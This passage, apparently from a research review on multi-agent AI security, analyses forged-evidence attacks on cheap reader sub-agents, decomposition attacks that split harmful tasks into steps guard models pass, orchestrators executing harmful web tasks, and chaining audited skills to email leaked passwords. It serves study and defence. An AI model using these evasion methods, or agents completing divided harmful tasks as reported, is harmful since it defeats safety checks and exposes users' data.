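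Written rules affect a model's behaviour only once it has been trained to follow them. Instruction-hierarchy training uses examples in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one, such as a web page that tells an agent to abandon the user's task, and teaches the model to follow the higher one. This training is suited to the older injection templates, which openly contradict the user and which Triedman and colleagues found almost useless as attacks. It does much less against their false error message, because the code runner receives only one instruction, from the highest-ranked sender it can see, and nothing contradicts it.

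### How outside text gains authority on the way down

If every agent in the office assistant follows these rules, the supplier's text can still end up as an order. It counts only as information while the reader and the orchestrator handle it, but once the orchestrator assigns the fix to the code runner, the same content becomes an instruction from a principal. The rules rank a message by its sender, while its danger depends on everyone who influenced it:

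authority under the rules = rank of the sender

authority that would be safe = lowest rank among all the sources that shaped the message

The code runner can calculate the first but not the second, because the task does not come with a list of its sources. Chu says sub-agents carry out an orchestrator's instructions without independently verifying them. Delegation depends on this to some extent, because a code runner that asked the purchasing manager to confirm every task would save her very little work.

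Operators also get the benefit of the doubt because of their higher rank. Anthropic wants Claude to follow an operator's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, even an unstated one, and to give less latitude as the potential harm grows. This makes sense for a business with odd but harmless policies, but when a misled orchestrator fills the operator's role, Claude gives the supplier's request the same latitude.

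An agent that recognises malware should refuse to run it, whatever the sender's rank, so the malware experiments mostly expose a failure in the agent's check for harm. That check offers less protection when the task looks innocent. In the session-token theft that Malla and Siby staged, the file agent's last task looked like a routine upload of a configuration file, so neither the sender's rank nor the visible content gave the agent a reason to refuse.

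Willison and Bista's blunter rule would close this gap by reducing a model's privileges to those of the lowest-ranked author whose text it processes. But after reading a report on one supplier's quote, an orchestrator could then assign only tasks that the supplier could have requested. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* gives developers the milder advice that untrusted data should never directly drive an agent's behaviour, and that only specific structured fields should pass from outside material to the next step. OpenAI adds that this greatly reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. If the office assistant's reader could return only a price, a delivery date and one of a few fixed error codes, the supplier could still lie about the price, but the false fix would never reach the orchestrator.

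## What is lost when a weaker agent reads for a stronger one

If the supplier lies about a price, whichever model opens the file has to catch the lie. Reading many long files is expensive, so a developer has a good reason to have a cheap model read them and keep the strong one for planning.

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested how delegating file searches to a cheaper model affects the orchestrator in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. When the orchestrator searched a set of files itself, one kind of forged evidence misled it on 1 of 180 questions. When a cheaper model searched the files and reported back, the same orchestrator gave the forger's answer on 75. This is a workshop paper, and no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment yet.

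### A forgery with two flaws

Each question was about an invented fact, such as which of two fictional people designed an agreement, so no model could answer from memory. Wang and Mannby left the genuine record in the store and added forgeries. A careful reader could catch each forgery because it was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked the accession line, a catalogue entry that all the genuine records had.

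The forgeries took several forms. A *correction notice* claimed that the genuine record had been amended. A *false annotation*, signed with a senior archivist's title, claimed that the record had been misread. In *repetition*, several later sources all gave the false version. The *stacked* forgery combined all three in five documents, in a store of 35 files. Wang and Mannby counted a *harmful revision* when an agent answered correctly from a clean store but gave the forger's answer after the forgery was added.

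None of these documents contains instructions for the reader. Wang and Mannby also tested a conventional prompt injection, with an explicit instruction to automated readers, and the agents resisted it in every setting. Their main results therefore concern false evidence, like the opinions that Zhang and colleagues planted in search results. The rules about whose instructions to follow offer little protection against such evidence.

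In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 was the orchestrator and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the cheaper reader. In Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to GPT-5.6 Terra. Wang and Mannby also wrote a 200-line program, the reference harness, to run other pairs of models the same way.

The experiments forced the orchestrator to delegate. In Claude Code, the orchestrator had no file tools. Codex has no switch to remove them, so there the orchestrator was told to delegate and each run was checked. An orchestrator free to choose might have opened the suspicious file itself, so the results don't show how often the failure would happen in ordinary use.

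Wang and Mannby also describe the cheaper sub-agent as each product's default. Explore, Claude Code's built-in search agent, did run on Haiku 4.5 by default in October 2025, according to the product manager Catherine Wu (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic now runs Explore on the main conversation's model, or on Opus for many users whose main model is the more expensive Fable, and offers Haiku as a way to cut costs. Codex sub-agents also inherit the main agent's model unless someone sets another, although OpenAI recommends Terra for read-heavy scans and reviewing large files. The pairings in the experiment are therefore cost-saving options that both companies suggest but many users will never have switched on.

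### When a cheaper model does the reading

The table gives the number of harmful revisions out of 180. A dash means that Wang and Mannby did not run that combination.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads | Cheaper model answers alone | Orchestrator delegates to cheaper model | Orchestrator delegates to a model of its own tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false annotation | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
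| Claude Code, stacked | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, false annotation | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, stacked | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, repetition | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Two controls suggest that the sub-agent's weakness matters more than the handover. When the store contained no forgery, delegation caused no harmful revisions in either product, so agents don't simply garble the answer as they pass it on. The errors almost disappeared when the sub-agent was as strong as the orchestrator.

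The reference harness showed the same pattern for repeated false sources. Three orchestrators made no errors in 540 runs when they read the files themselves, 11 in 540 when they delegated to a copy of their own model, and 553 in 900 when they delegated to a weaker one. Two of the weaker models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, predate 2025, but the failure rate was no lower with the newer ones. It was highest (148 of 180) with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model. Wang and Mannby say that errors rise steadily as the sub-agent gets weaker, but they don't rank the sub-agents' strength separately, and it would be odd to rank gpt-oss-20b below GPT-3.5-turbo, as their claim would require.

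The effect also appeared in small tests with an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive. In these tests combined, the orchestrator made no errors in 59 direct runs and 32 errors in 60 delegated runs. The effect did not appear in a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with a single search. This exception is important because searching code is the main use of both products.

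Delegation makes a difference only when the strong model would have caught the forgery itself. Sol accepted the correction notice on 172 of 180 questions even without a weaker model reading for it. When Wang and Mannby removed the two flaws from that notice, Opus 5 accepted it on 175 questions and Sol on all 180, and delegation no longer made things worse. A competent forger would copy the accession line and choose a later date, and a strong reader would then be of little use.

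The paper's claim that orchestrators made only two harmful revisions in 1,080 direct runs is misleading on its own because it covers only combinations in which the orchestrator did well. Across all direct runs in the main results, orchestrators accepted the forgery in 686 of 2,340, or 29%.

The stacked forgery fooled both orchestrators less often than the correction notice alone did, even though it contains such a notice. Perhaps five suspicious documents make a careful reader wary when one does not.

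### What the report leaves out

Claude Code lets its users see what a sub-agent sends back, so Wang and Mannby could compare the reports with the files. When Opus 5 read the stacked forgery itself, it pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 runs. When Haiku read it for Opus, its reports mentioned the missing provenance in only 96 of 180 runs. In the other 84, Opus received the false claim without the main reason to doubt it.

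The stronger agent gave the forger's answer after 54 of the 84 reports that omitted the warning (64%) and after 21 of the 96 that kept it (22%). But Wang and Mannby did not control what Haiku included, and a confusing set of files could have led Haiku both to omit the warning and to endorse the false claim. The pattern was weaker for the false annotation. Haiku mentioned the missing provenance in 55 of 180 reports. Harm followed 4 of those 55 (7%) and 16 of the other 125 (13%), a difference that could easily be chance. A proper test would add or delete the warning in otherwise identical reports.

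Opus was also partly at fault. It almost never accepted the forgery when it read the files itself, but it accepted the claim in 22% of the runs in which a report described the same problem.

Wang and Mannby suggest that delegation suppresses checking. On the stacked forgery, the orchestrator averaged 6.3 turns with tools when it read the files itself and 3.2 when it delegated. A report looks like a finished answer, so the orchestrator may see no reason to check further. This would also explain the result on the code repository, where checking takes almost no effort. They acknowledge that this is only a hypothesis, because delegation changes both what the orchestrator sees and how many steps it takes. They have not run the experiment that would separate these effects, in which the orchestrator would still delegate but be either required or forbidden to look at the original record once.

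*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the term *provenance loss* when a system discards information about where a piece of text came from, who contributed it or how it was derived. A later agent may read the same words and be unable to tell whether they came from a web page, a user's preference, another model's guess or company policy. It can then give them more authority than their origin warrants.

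This loss also occurs when no agent is weaker than the others. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article through chains of 100 relays, all running Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each relay saw only the previous message and an instruction to share its important parts. About nine of the 26 tracked details survived to the end, always including the name of the city. Hedges and attributed claims had a half-life of one relay, and quotations lasted one to three. A councilman's opinion that costs would probably rise can thus become a plain statement that they will.

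Their figures for each type of detail come from one article and one model, and real teams rarely pass a message on 100 times. However, most of the loss came in the first 20 relays, and the hedges disappeared almost immediately. Ghafouri and Ferrara also found that repeated relaying makes overconfident text more cautious, so everything moves towards a moderate tone. For a forged record, this could be worse than exaggeration, because doubtful and genuine claims end up sounding equally certain.

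Agents lose the same information when they condense their notes into long-term memory. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found this with several models. Adding "probably" to a sentence barely changes its position in the numerical index that the system searches, but a simple classifier can still detect the hedge there. The hedge disappears when a model rewrites the note.

If every model drops such details, a strong sub-agent probably drops some too. This probably does so little harm because the strong sub-agent rejects the forgery before it writes the report. A weak sub-agent decides less carefully whether to reject the forgery, and its summary then leaves out the details the orchestrator would need to reverse that decision.

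Developers want summaries to leave things out. Anthropic recommends sub-agents for side tasks that would otherwise fill the main conversation with search results and file contents. Delegation can also improve the reading. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared 600 document reviews in which agents had to use sub-agents with 600 in which they could not. The agents with sub-agents covered more of the material and reported more of the planted details. A developer who bans delegation to avoid forged evidence may therefore get an agent that never opens the relevant file.

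### Giving the source back

In a separate simulation, Wang and Mannby built a chain of three agents. An attacker argued with a worker, the worker wrote a report of its conclusion, and an aggregator answered the question from that report. With an honest worker, five aggregators made no errors in 780 runs. When the attacker had fooled the worker, the aggregators repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 runs. The five included Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, which Wang and Mannby describe as resistant to the same attacker when they face it directly.

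This near-total failure is weak evidence about the aggregators' judgement. Each had a single report, no source and a question with two possible answers, so it had no grounds to reject the report's answer. When Wang and Mannby supplied the source along with the report, the workers were wrong as often as before, but the aggregators made no errors in 780 runs.

Access to the source also protected weak models from persuasion. In another simulation, a supposed expert made a false claim and attached a citation. Haiku 4.5 changed a correct answer on 112 of 180 questions when it could no longer see the source and on none when it could. Of the 13 models, only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, ever changed a correct answer with the source in view.

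Wang and Mannby then tried some defences in a real harness, where delegation had caused harm in 15 of 40 runs. A verifier that required the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to 3. A sceptical verifier, told only that the store might be unreliable, reduced it to 1. With 40 runs each, these results don't show which verifier is better, and the improvement can't be credited to quotation when suspicion alone did as well. Quoting had a clearer advantage in the simulations, where it eliminated the error for all three models tested. A verifier that only asserted the right answer protected two of them but did not fully protect GPT-4o-mini.

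When the orchestrator was told to read the record itself, it made no errors in 40 runs. This is the simplest remedy, but it gives up part of the saving. It is most practical when the answer depends on one or two records that the orchestrator can open after the sub-agent finds them. In the office assistant, the orchestrator could leave the search to the reader and open only the winning quote before it writes to finance.

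Claims are harder to trace to their sources in longer chains of agents, because one sentence in a report may combine claims from several files. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that systems link each claim to its evidence and record which decisions that source may influence. For example, if a manager approved sending a report to one recipient, the summary should state that the approval covers only that recipient. Keeping these links intact while agents merge and rewrite text is an open problem, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence through agent systems.

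Having the source in context may not be enough for a model to answer correctly if the source takes work to use. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small open models all the data they needed to answer a question, along with a parent agent's outdated conclusion. Without a corrected note beside it, the models adopted that conclusion in 69% to 97% of cases. The answer required adding up or counting many items, which takes more work than noticing a wrong date. These models have at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that attaching the files will always work as well as it did for Wang and Mannby's aggregators.

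### Does the sender's role matter?

The malware experiments described earlier left open whether models treat a message differently because of who sent it. Wang and Mannby kept the text of a false report the same and changed only how it arrived. Models adopted it in 102 of 120 runs (85%) when it came back as a sub-agent's tool result and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it came as a message from a peer.

Whether a message comes from a peer or a sub-agent seems to matter, but less than Wang and Mannby's first comparison implied. In that comparison, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected every peer message but accepted the same fabrication from a sub-agent. Wang and Mannby estimate that about half of the apparent gap came from how they set up the comparison rather than from the sender's role. Their stricter test included only 39 runs with peer messages.

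This counts somewhat against the idea that agents are especially inclined to trust their peers. The models accepted tool results more readily than messages from peers, even though tool results have no authority to give instructions under OpenAI's rules. A model may well treat its own tools' output as an observation and a peer's message as an opinion.

### Is a system only as safe as its weakest agent?

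Taken literally, the title of Wang and Mannby's paper means that a system should fail as often as its weakest member does alone. Three combinations in the main results allow a check, because they include the weak reader's own score. The system's position between its two members is

share of the gap = (system's failures − orchestrator's failures) / (weak reader's failures − orchestrator's failures)

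where 0% means as safe as the orchestrator and 100% means as unsafe as the weak reader. For the false annotation, the result is 90% in Claude Code and 76% in Codex. For the stacked forgery it is 55%, roughly halfway. Haiku alone failed on 136 questions and the system on 75, so adding Opus seems to have prevented a good many errors. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, since an orchestrator usually asked its sub-agent to summarise the files, while a model working alone had to choose between two names.

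The match is weaker still for individual questions. If the orchestrator simply repeated its reader's mistakes, the system should fail on the same facts that the reader fails on alone. If the two sets of failures were unrelated, the expected overlap would be

expected shared failures = reader's failures × system's failures / 180

| Product and forgery | Reader alone fails | System fails | Both fail on the same fact | Expected if unrelated |
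|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false annotation | 22 | 20 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Codex, false annotation | 58 | 44 | 20 | 14.2 |
| Claude Code, stacked | 136 | 75 | 57 | 56.7 |

Only the Codex overlap is statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.04). Claude Code failed on 20 facts with the false annotation, and Haiku had handled 15 of them correctly on its own.

Luck may account for some of this. When Wang and Mannby measured the same fact twice, the results disagreed 13% of the time, so a second solo run by Haiku would also have failed on somewhat different facts. Delegation may also create errors of its own, for instance when a report mentions both versions and the orchestrator picks the wrong one. Several solo runs on each fact would help distinguish these explanations. For now, the data support the claim that a weak reader can sharply raise a system's error rate, but not predictions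 about which answers will be wrong.

Which agent is weaker can depend on the attack. Across 18 models in the simulations, those that best resisted a peer's unsupported claim tended to be the most easily misled by a forged document. GPT-5.6 Sol never accepted the peer's claim but always accepted the document. Llama 3.3 70B, a much older and less capable model, accepted the document only 5% of the time. A developer who chose between these two models by general ability would have assigned the reading to the one more easily misled by the forged document.

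Independent work on unreliable agents also shows that the orchestrator matters more than this section's title implies. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, gave an orchestrator 1,000 decision problems and divided the relevant facts among several other agents. In one condition, one of these agents first answered for the wrong place, period or definition, and corrected itself only if the orchestrator noticed and asked again. The other agents always ran on the same model, but accuracy depended heavily on the orchestrator. It fell from 96.7% to 90.7% with Claude Opus 5 as the orchestrator, from 98.7% to 45.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 92.6% to 14.5% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

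The mistakes in that benchmark were scripted and the colleague always had the right answer ready, so they are easier to recover from than a forgery that has deceived the reader. Still, Sol asked no corrective question in more than half of its runs with the misleading colleague. This fits the suspicion that orchestrators accept plausible reports without checking, and it shows that some strong models check far more than others.

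The weakest-link idea also fits poorly with research on ordinary performance. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, replaced members of a simulated five-agent software team with a weaker model. A weak engineer ruined the project, while a weak product manager only made it worse. With several weak members, the team did worse than its weakest member alone would explain, and its performance was close to the product of the separate effects:

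team performance = effect of member 1 × effect of member 2 × …

The weak model dates from 2024, and finishing a program differs from resisting an attacker. But if security followed a similar pattern, two mediocre readers in sequence would be more dangerous than either alone, and a rule that judged the pair by its weaker reader would miss the added danger.

Models of different strengths can also do better together than alone. In *AgentFugue* (2026), they shared notes through a common hub, with no attacker present. The weaker models gained most, and even the strongest improved by a few points. Every agent there worked on the problem directly, whereas Wang and Mannby's orchestrator depended on a single reader.

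In Wang and Mannby's tests, using the orchestrator's own model as the reader removed almost all the errors but cost more. This would not help against a forgery that the orchestrator's model also accepts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, which makes them less able to correct each other. Sol accepted the flawed correction notice on 172 of 180 questions when it read the files itself, and a second copy of Sol would probably have reported the same thing.

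## Why no single agent may see that a divided task is harmful

A stronger model can detect a forged record only if the text it reads contains signs of forgery. When two agents each handle half of a task, the combined result may be harmful even though neither half shows any sign of harm. In that case, replacing either agent with a stronger model makes no difference.

### The limit on a local check

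Suppose the purchasing manager's company lets staff copy its customer list to an internal archive and send its product list to an outside partner, but forbids sending the customer list outside. In the office assistant, the database agent exports the customer list, and the mail agent delivers the file without opening it.

| Job | Database agent sees | Mail agent sees | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
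| Archive the customers | Customer list | Internal archive | Yes |
| Update the partner | Product list | Outside partner | Yes |
| Leak the customers | Customer list | Outside partner | No |

The two allowed jobs come up equally often, and each half of the forbidden job also occurs in one of them. If the database agent refuses to export any customer list, it catches every leak but also blocks half of the allowed jobs. If it never refuses, it blocks nothing and misses every leak. If it refuses customer lists with probability p, its errors add up to

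miss rate + false-alarm rate = (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2

which is never below 0.5. The mail agent has the same problem with outside addresses. A check that sees both the list and the address makes no errors, because that pair never occurs in an allowed job.

The general version compares two probability distributions. Let P describe what an agent sees in harmless jobs, and Q what it sees in harmful ones. The *total variation distance*, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of views. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Any check that uses only the agent's own view obeys

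miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

In the example, the distance is 0.5 for each agent and 1 for the check on both halves.

This is a standard result in statistics. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents*, apply it to an agent that has only a record from an earlier step to tell it whether an action is permitted. The proof is short. If f(v) is the probability that the check stops a job when it sees v, the false-alarm rate is the average of f under P, and the miss rate is 1 minus its average under Q. The sum is therefore

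1 − (average of f under Q − average of f under P)

and because f lies between 0 and 1, the difference in brackets cannot exceed TV(P, Q). Dong and colleagues also prove that copying or reformatting the record cannot improve the result. Only new information can, such as the user's original request.

The limit applies to the sum of the errors, so an agent can still avoid all misses by refusing everything, but in practice the false alarms make that unattractive. If one job in 1,000 is a leak, a database agent that refuses every request for a customer list blocks about 500 allowed jobs for each leak it catches.

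Adding a second strict agent makes this worse if either refusal stops the job. The database agent then blocks the archiving and the mail agent blocks the partner update, so the assistant can do nothing. If the system stops only when both agents object, it makes no errors, because only the leak triggers both. A yes or no from each agent would be enough if something combined the answers. But the developer has to know in advance which combination is dangerous, because an agent told only to refuse harmful tasks has no reason to object to an ordinary export.

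*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues formally that safety is not *compositional*, its term for a property that a system has whenever all its agents do. It constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but form an unsafe system. Testing each agent alone therefore cannot establish that the system is safe.

Neither result shows how often real jobs look like the example. A real mail agent might notice a revealing file name, and Dong and colleagues did not estimate P or Q in their experiments. Who divides the job also matters. In a *decomposition attack*, a user splits a harmful request so that no model receives all of it. An orchestrator can produce the same fragments through ordinary planning, but only after it has read the full request and had a chance to refuse.

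### When ordinary planning hides the goal

*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which an orchestrator divides the task. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, built SafeAgents, a framework that runs the same harmful requests through different systems, and used it to compare a single agent with five multi-agent designs. Three had a central orchestrator: Magentic-One and versions built with LangGraph and OpenAI's agent software. The other two, Swarm and a second LangGraph version, were decentralised, and their agents passed work directly to each other.

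The requests came from four benchmarks. RedCode contains requests to run harmful code, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) adds a malicious instruction to a harmless request. SafeArena contains requests for harmful actions on copies of real websites, and AgentHarm contains openly harmful tasks that need tools. All the agents in the main tests used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the rates are out of date and only the differences between designs are still of interest.

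The first number in each cell below is the percentage of tasks that the system refused, at once or partway through, and the second is the percentage it completed. It tried and failed at nearly all the rest.

| System | RedCode | ASB | SafeArena | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 27.6 / 62.5 | 6.5 / 81.5 | 20.0 / 46.0 | 40.4 / 57.3 |
| Magentic-One | 3.6 / 83.7 | 3.2 / 92.5 | 30.0 / 33.6 | 56.2 / 29.0 |
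| LangGraph, central | 11.9 / 52.8 | 23.2 / 75.6 | 58.0 / 16.8 | 79.5 / 19.0 |
| OpenAI, central | 6.8 / 69.8 | 19.9 / 70.7 | – | – |
| Swarm | 7.4 / 73.0 | 0.0 / 99.0 | 52.9 / 15.9 | 23.9 / 65.9 |
| LangGraph, decentralised | 34.7 / 24.5 | 6.0 / 84.0 | 48.0 / 17.6 | 63.0 / 27.6 |

The table has no SafeArena or AgentHarm entry for OpenAI's central design because Arora and colleagues give no SafeArena result for it and its AgentHarm shares add up to 113%. The Magentic-One team completed more harmful tasks than the single agent on RedCode and ASB, but fewer on SafeArena and AgentHarm.

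Arora and colleagues created a set of labels called DHARMA to find out where the refusals came from. The labels distinguish refusals or warnings by the planner from those by a sub-agent, and show whether the job stopped or the system carried on. Separate labels cover failures by the planner to produce a valid plan, technical errors, and *unmitigated execution*, in which no agent objected. GPT-4.1 assigned the labels by reading the logs.

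Arora and colleagues' best-known finding concerns how much of a task the orchestrator delegates at a time. Magentic-One gives its web agent *atomic instructions*, single actions such as opening a page or clicking a button, and takes back control after each one. LangGraph gives its web agent a larger subtask and lets it choose the actions. When asked to create a forum for attacking a well-known actor, Magentic-One's web agent carried out the individual clicks, while LangGraph's web agent received the entire task and refused it.

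They argue that atomic instructions hide the goal from sub-agents, and they cite the high rate of unmitigated execution in Magentic-One on SafeArena. The labels are less clear than the example:

| SafeArena runs | Magentic-One | LangGraph, central |
|---|---|---|
| Planner refused and the job stopped | 3.1% | 52.4% |
| Sub-agent refused and the job stopped | 30.5% | 15.6% |
| No agent objected | 66.4% | 30.4% |

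Most of the difference arises at the planner, which receives the full request in both systems. Among jobs that the planner did not stop, sub-agents stopped 31% in Magentic-One and 33% in LangGraph. If small instructions were the main problem, Magentic-One's share should be clearly lower. The comparison is imperfect because LangGraph's planner had probably already stopped the most obvious cases, leaving harder ones for its sub-agents. Even so, the labels do not show that small instructions caused the gap.

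The two systems also plan differently. Magentic-One writes its plan in a separate stage before delegating, while LangGraph plans as it delegates. Arora and colleagues suspect that Magentic-One's orchestrator then follows its plan without reconsidering the goal. The systems also arrange the plan and the request differently in the model's context. A cleaner experiment would use one framework and change only the size of the instructions.

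Dividing a task into small instructions doesn't always hide the harm. When Arora and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-30B, a smaller 2025 model, Magentic-One's planner stopped none of the AgentHarm tasks, but its sub-agents stopped 82%. Those tasks are openly harmful, so a single step may reveal the harm. On RedCode, the same sub-agents stopped fewer than 1% of tasks.

Sharing more context helped in some cases. On RedCode, the decentralised LangGraph design completed 24.5% of harmful tasks, compared with 52.8% for the centralised design. On SafeArena, both decentralised designs did much better than the single agent or Magentic-One, mostly refusing after they had started work (48% of Swarm's runs and 44% of LangGraph's). These results fit Arora and colleagues' explanation that each agent saw the full context and could object on its turn.

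However, the advantage was not general. The central LangGraph design did slightly better than the decentralised one on SafeArena, although the paper states the opposite, and it also did better on ASB and AgentHarm. Swarm completed the most harmful tasks of any system in the table on those last two benchmarks. An agent with full context has the information it needs to refuse, but it may not use it.

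Working around a sub-agent's refusal, as systems did in the hijacking experiments, was rare here, occurring in at most 4.7% of runs in any central design with a reliable count. Jobs more often continued after the planner had refused or given a warning, which happened in 44% of runs of OpenAI's design on ASB.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern in CoAct-1, a multi-agent system that operates a computer. Almost all refusals came from the orchestrator before it had delegated anything. A model that operated the screen refused tasks when it worked alone but almost never inside the system.

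The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 all of the orchestrator's subtasks as one sequence. In one example, the model followed the steps and ran a malicious script. It had the full sequence, so missing steps cannot fully explain why it complied. Perhaps the orchestrator's wording left out the purpose of the job. The paper also suggests that models check for harm mainly when they first see a task and seldom reconsider after starting. If so, a sub-agent with the complete history might still not object.

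### When the user divides the job

Experiments on deliberately dividing a harmful task largely go back to *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024). The attacker uses a *frontier model*, one of the most capable available, which refuses malicious requests, and a weaker model, which refuses fewer of them but often can't do the difficult parts. The attacker therefore gives the difficult, harmless work to the frontier model and the easy, malicious work to the weaker one.

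In one test, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model wrote a secure program, and the weak model then edited it to add the flaw. Across 300 tasks, Llama 2 70B succeeded 2.0% of the time in a single attempt and 3.3% when it did both halves itself. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded either way. Together, the two models succeeded 42.7% of the time. However, Mixtral 8x7B did no better with Claude 3 Haiku (24.3%) than alone (25.3%).

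GPT-4 judged the programs, and all the models are now old, so the numbers are out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on them. The strong model receives the same request that an honest programmer would send, so for it P and Q are identical and the distance between them is zero. The error rates of any check on that request must then add up to at least 1, so no check can do better than a coin toss. To reduce misuse, the strong model would have to refuse honest programmers just as often as it refuses misusers.

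Jones and colleagues also automated the division, so a person doesn't need to find the split. The weak model proposed related harmless problems, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples for the original malicious task. The strong model never has to produce anything malicious.

In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) develop a version of an earlier argument, that a censored model can supply harmless parts which combine into something harmful, for questions with more than one possible purpose. They argue that training models to resist hostile prompts cannot make them safe, because the answer to an ordinary question may be what the attacker needs.

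*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) provides the most direct measurement for current agents. Its benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks, including data theft, forged audit records and financial fraud, in settings such as databases, code repositories and company chat. Software generated the tasks by filling in 101 handwritten templates with particular services and actions. Each template is a graph of steps that depend on each other.

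GPT-4o divided each task into six steps on average. For example, it could write sensitive details to a file in one step and refer only to the file in a later one. To test whether the steps looked harmless on their own, Kothamasu and colleagues gave all 1,522 separately to three *guard models*, which classify text as safe or harmful. Each guard labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the steps harmless. Even if every flagged step belonged to a different task, the strictest guard would have flagged a step in only about a fifth of the tasks.

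Seven models then attempted each task in two versions. In the whole version, the agent received the complete harmful request. In the divided version, it received the steps one at a time, in order, and the researchers cleared the conversation after each step to imitate an attacker with several accounts. Only the files and other changes left by earlier steps carried over. A divided task counts as refused if the agent refused any step, and as completed only if every required change took place.

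| Model | Refused, whole | Refused, divided | Completed, whole | Completed, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |

Refusals fell sharply for every model except Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely refused to begin with. When an agent failed to finish a divided task, it had usually made a mistake. Refusals accounted for 3% to 32% of these failures, depending on the model.

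Dividing a task makes it easier as well as less suspicious, so the rise in completed tasks reflects both effects. Five models completed none of the whole tasks, even those they accepted. As a control, Kothamasu and colleagues ran the whole tasks on a small Llama model with its refusal training removed, and it completed none of them even though it never refused. The refusal rate is therefore the better measure of how well division hides a task's harmfulness.

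Even that measure is confounded, because the whole version of a task states the harmful aim openly while the steps use the language of routine maintenance. Showing the agent all the neutral steps together, or letting it remember the earlier ones, would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of division. DecompBench tests neither condition, and because it contains only harmful tasks, it measures misses but not false alarms.

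The newest models completed fewer divided tasks than the cheaper ones. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, based on the logs, but refusals also explain a good part of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 20 percentage points fewer tasks than GPT-5-mini and refused 11 points more. Claude Opus 5 completed 25 points fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5 and refused 8 points more. The large models had only one run each, so the exact share due to refusals is uncertain, but these models do seem to remain somewhat cautious when a task is divided.

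The same pattern is weaker on an older benchmark, MT-AgentRisk. Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of the models on its 365 tasks, which were adapted from other benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 55% of the whole tasks and 20% of the divided ones, while GPT-5-mini refused 46% and 24%. Tasks designed for division are probably easier to split cleanly, so DecompBench may overstate how well an attacker could split an arbitrary harmful goal.

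DecompBench gives the steps to one agent in sequence, but clearing the agent's memory puts it in much the same position as a series of new sub-agents. The low refusal rates therefore probably carry over to sub-agents that receive similar steps. The benchmark has no orchestrator, though, and an orchestrator running on one of the tested models would usually refuse the whole request before dividing it. To avoid that refusal, an attacker would have to submit the steps as separate jobs or find a system with an orchestrator less likely to refuse.

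### Harm assembled from separate skills

A *skill* is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. People share skills through public marketplaces, which scan each package before offering it. These scans have the same limitation as the database agent, because they cover one package at a time and not what an agent will combine it with. Two studies from 2026 tested what a single agent does with several skills in sequence.

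*CompoSkill* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses popular marketplace skills that had passed the platform's audit. The attacker leaves the skills unchanged and only plants a request in material that the agent reads while working. In one example, an agent preparing a software release finds a request on a web page to send the current settings to outside auditors. Each skill then works as described. One reads the settings, which include database passwords, another formats them as a report, and a third emails the report.

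Liu and colleagues call the three stages *source*, *bridge* and *terminal*. To find promising chains, they drew a graph that links one skill to the next if the second can use something in the first's output. They scored each chain by how well the outputs and inputs matched, multiplied by the risk ratings of the source and terminal skills. They then tested 380 tasks on two agent platforms, Nanobot and OpenClaw.

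They counted a chain as *formed* when the agent passed the same sensitive material through all the stages, and as *completed* when the last stage had its harmful effect, such as actually sending the data. The overall results for an attacker who doesn't name any skills are:

| Model | Nanobot: formed | Nanobot: completed | OpenClaw: formed | OpenClaw: completed |
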